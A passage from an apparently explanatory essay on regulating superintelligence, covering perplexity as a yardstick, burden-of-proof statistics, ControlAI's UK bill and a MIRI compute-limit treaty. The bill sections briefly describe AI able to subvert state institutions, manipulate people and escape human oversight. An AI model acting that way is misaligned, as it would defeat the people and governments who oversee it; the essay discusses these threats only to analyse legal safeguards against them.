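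| Efficiency at learning new skills | Not supported |
| Economic replacement of workers | Undecided without evidence about jobs |
| Rejection of AGI as a yes-or-no question | No verdict |

One person both made the selection and scored it, and Aguilera Briones says that others still need to repeat the work. But even if the exact scores changed, anyone who could choose among these approaches after seeing the evidence could also choose the answer.

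As a remedy, Aguilera Briones proposes auditing each definition by asking who wrote it, who stands to gain from it, who certifies the results, whether outsiders can verify them and who may revise it. A criterion can be true even if its author profits from it, but the author's interest is a reason to check it before adopting it as a public standard.

OpenAI's latest proposal would do poorly in this audit. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, argued on 30 November for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". As the main yardstick, alongside other evaluations, they suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text:

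perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the *i*th piece before seeing it, and *N* is the number of pieces. A model that always gave the correct piece a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. The formula is the reciprocal of the geometric mean of the probabilities, so a single piece with a probability near zero can raise the perplexity a great deal.

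Perplexity is easy to measure, covers all kinds of text and doesn't require a list of tasks, though someone still has to choose the text. It also doesn't compare the model with people. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch. The report adds that OpenAI's published figures come from its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

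Secret tests would prevent a developer from training its model on the answers. The non-profit organisation ControlAI takes this approach in its draft British law, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. An inspector could test a company's AI without letting the company watch or keep the questions, and the minister could publish only general conclusions. But this secrecy would give the regulator the power that Aguilera Briones worries about. A company that suspected an unfair choice of tasks would have no way to show it. A court could perhaps let an independent expert see the test in confidence.

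### Who has to prove what

On a single task, an inconclusive test counts against whoever has the burden of proof. With many tasks, the outcome also depends on the rule for combining the results.

Suppose an AI truly outperforms humans by the required margin on each of 100 tasks, and each test has a 95% chance of confirming this, independently of the others. If the law required the regulator to prove a lead on every task, the chance of doing so would be 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, so the ban would almost never apply to a system it was meant to cover. If the law required proof on at least 95 tasks, the chance would rise to about 62%.

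Moving the burden of proof to the developer doesn't fix a rule based on the weakest task, because the developer would have to show only that its AI falls short on one task. If the AI's true lead were exactly equal to the margin on every task, and each test had a 5% chance of wrongly showing a shortfall, the developer would find at least one apparent shortfall 99.4% of the time. To prevent this, the regulator would have to demand much stronger evidence for each task or make the developer name the task in advance.

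A longer test usually narrows a confidence interval, but not when its tasks are too easy. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was wide, 5 to 66 hours, for this reason. If the legal limit were 40 hours, nobody could prove whether the model was above or below it without harder tasks. Until someone wrote them, the model would be legal only if the regulator had the burden of proof. Putting the burden on companies gives them a reason to pay for better tests, but they shouldn't write those tests themselves.

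Companies have proposed another kind of burden for themselves. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI thinks that developers should show that their safeguards are sufficient before building more powerful systems. A developer would have to prove that it was safe to cross the line, rather than that its AI was below it. The first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants mandatory risk assessments before training, independent tests, and government power to block unsafe models, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reported. Uncertainty about an AI's ability would matter less under these schemes, but evidence about safeguards can be just as uncertain.

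The standard of proof could also depend on the legal consequence. ControlAI's draft lets the minister issue an emergency order if the minister "reasonably believes" that an AI's dangerous skills have reached, or are approaching, a level that threatens national security. The order can stop an activity for up to six months, even if the company hasn't broken the law, and the minister must report to Parliament before renewing it. Requiring only reasonable belief for such an order seems sensible when the interval is wide, since a mistaken pause does less damage than a mistaken conviction.

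Under the draft's harsher criminal offences, an individual could face life imprisonment for recklessly risking the development of superintelligence. A court would presume a substantial risk if the person's work had produced a "material improvement" in a listed skill. The prosecution would still have to show that a reasonable person with the same knowledge wouldn't have gone ahead. The draft doesn't specify whether the accused could rebut the presumption of risk, although it does let contrary evidence rebut a related presumption about ignoring official precautions.

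### The UK bill: defining superintelligence by what it can do to the state

ControlAI's draft defines a superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage the United Kingdom's security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) quotes almost identical words from the bill that the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in September. ControlAI's draft doesn't compare AI with people on any task.

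This definition avoids most of the difficulties in comparing scores, because nobody has to choose a human baseline, a common unit or a required margin. The contract AI would stay legal however much it outperformed the lawyers. The definition also describes the danger that worries the bill's supporters. An AI could be dangerous in this sense and still be worse at interviewing than a good human interviewer, so a rule based on the weakest task would not cover it.

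But although the definition avoids something hard to measure, nobody can safely test whether an AI meets it, because that would mean letting the AI try to overthrow the government. Whether an AI qualified would also depend on the defences as much as on the AI, so the same system might stop counting as a superintelligence after the police improved their computer security. And a narrow hacking program that could disable police communications might qualify, even though few people would call it superintelligent.

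The draft deals with the testing problem by regulating four "precursor skills": breaking into computer systems, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money and other resources, and developing dangerous technologies such as weapons. Each counts only if the AI can do it without meaningful human direction. The draft would make it an offence to deliberately work towards a material improvement in any of these skills, or to deliberately try to automate AI research.

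An improvement is "material" if an expert in AI evaluation would consider it a meaningful increase in the AI's ability, so the AI is compared with its own earlier state rather than with people. Official thresholds could be evidence of this, but not conclusive evidence. GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0% on the newer ExploitBench, up from its predecessor's 5.5%, and most experts would probably call that a meaningful increase. A gain from 39% to 41% would be harder to judge, and several small gains could add up to a large one without any of them being material.

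ControlAI has also worked with Sobel on an amendment that would let ministers order data centres to shut down in an emergency. The amendment's definition, in ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, covers AI systems that can autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight and upend international stability. A system seems to need all three abilities to qualify, so this definition is probably narrower than the bill's.

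The bill has made little progress. The government declined to support it on 8 September, the day Sobel presented it, and Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, considered it unlikely to become law, although ministers were still exploring narrower measures. Private member's bills like this one very rarely become law because Parliament gives them so little time, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. A week after Sobel presented the bill, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back it, and the government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

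The Commons had scheduled the second reading, the first debate on a bill's general principles, for 13 November. MPs probably didn't debate the bill that day, since *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) describes a debate on 19 November as the first in the Commons chamber on the subject. The Welsh MP Ben Lake had requested that debate, which was separate from the bill. At the end of the month, Burnham called for an international agreement that people must always keep control of AI. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails, including checks by independent experts, but no ban on superintelligence.

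### The MIRI draft: limiting computing power

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty, led by the United States and China, that would limit how much computation anyone may use to train an AI. The limit is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps that computer chips perform. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that has long warned about superintelligence. It gives a demanding description of superintelligence, AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks", but doesn't propose testing whether a system fits it.

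| Computation used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No restriction |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Only with approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |

Operations can be counted, so the threshold doesn't depend on a marking scheme or a choice of tasks, and a company can work out before it starts whether it will exceed the threshold. Inspectors would check chips instead of AI abilities. Nobody could keep more computing power in one place than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide, except in monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, together they would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, but about a week to reach 10²².

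The limit is low enough that a company could keep using DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B but couldn't train another model on the same scale. Scher and colleagues estimate that training those two models took about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, respectively. They chose a low threshold because nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous system, and they accept that the agreement would mean giving up some beneficial AI.

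Computation is also a poor guide to ability. An inefficient training run of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal even if the resulting model did worse than trainee lawyers, while a small model that checked contracts better than any lawyer would be legal. A fixed limit also allows stronger systems as training methods improve. If methods became three times as efficient every year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would after about two years achieve what takes 10²⁵ today. The House version of the Sanders–Casar bill starts to treat a system as "advanced" and subject to its pause at 10²⁵ FLOP, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

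To handle this, the House bill would have the head of the new department adjust the bill's figure every year, while Scher and colleagues would restrict research into better training methods. Such research is much harder to police than chips, because a researcher can have an idea without buying any hardware. Inspectors would also have to judge which research leads towards superintelligence, and they would need experts for that just as much as for judging the essays.
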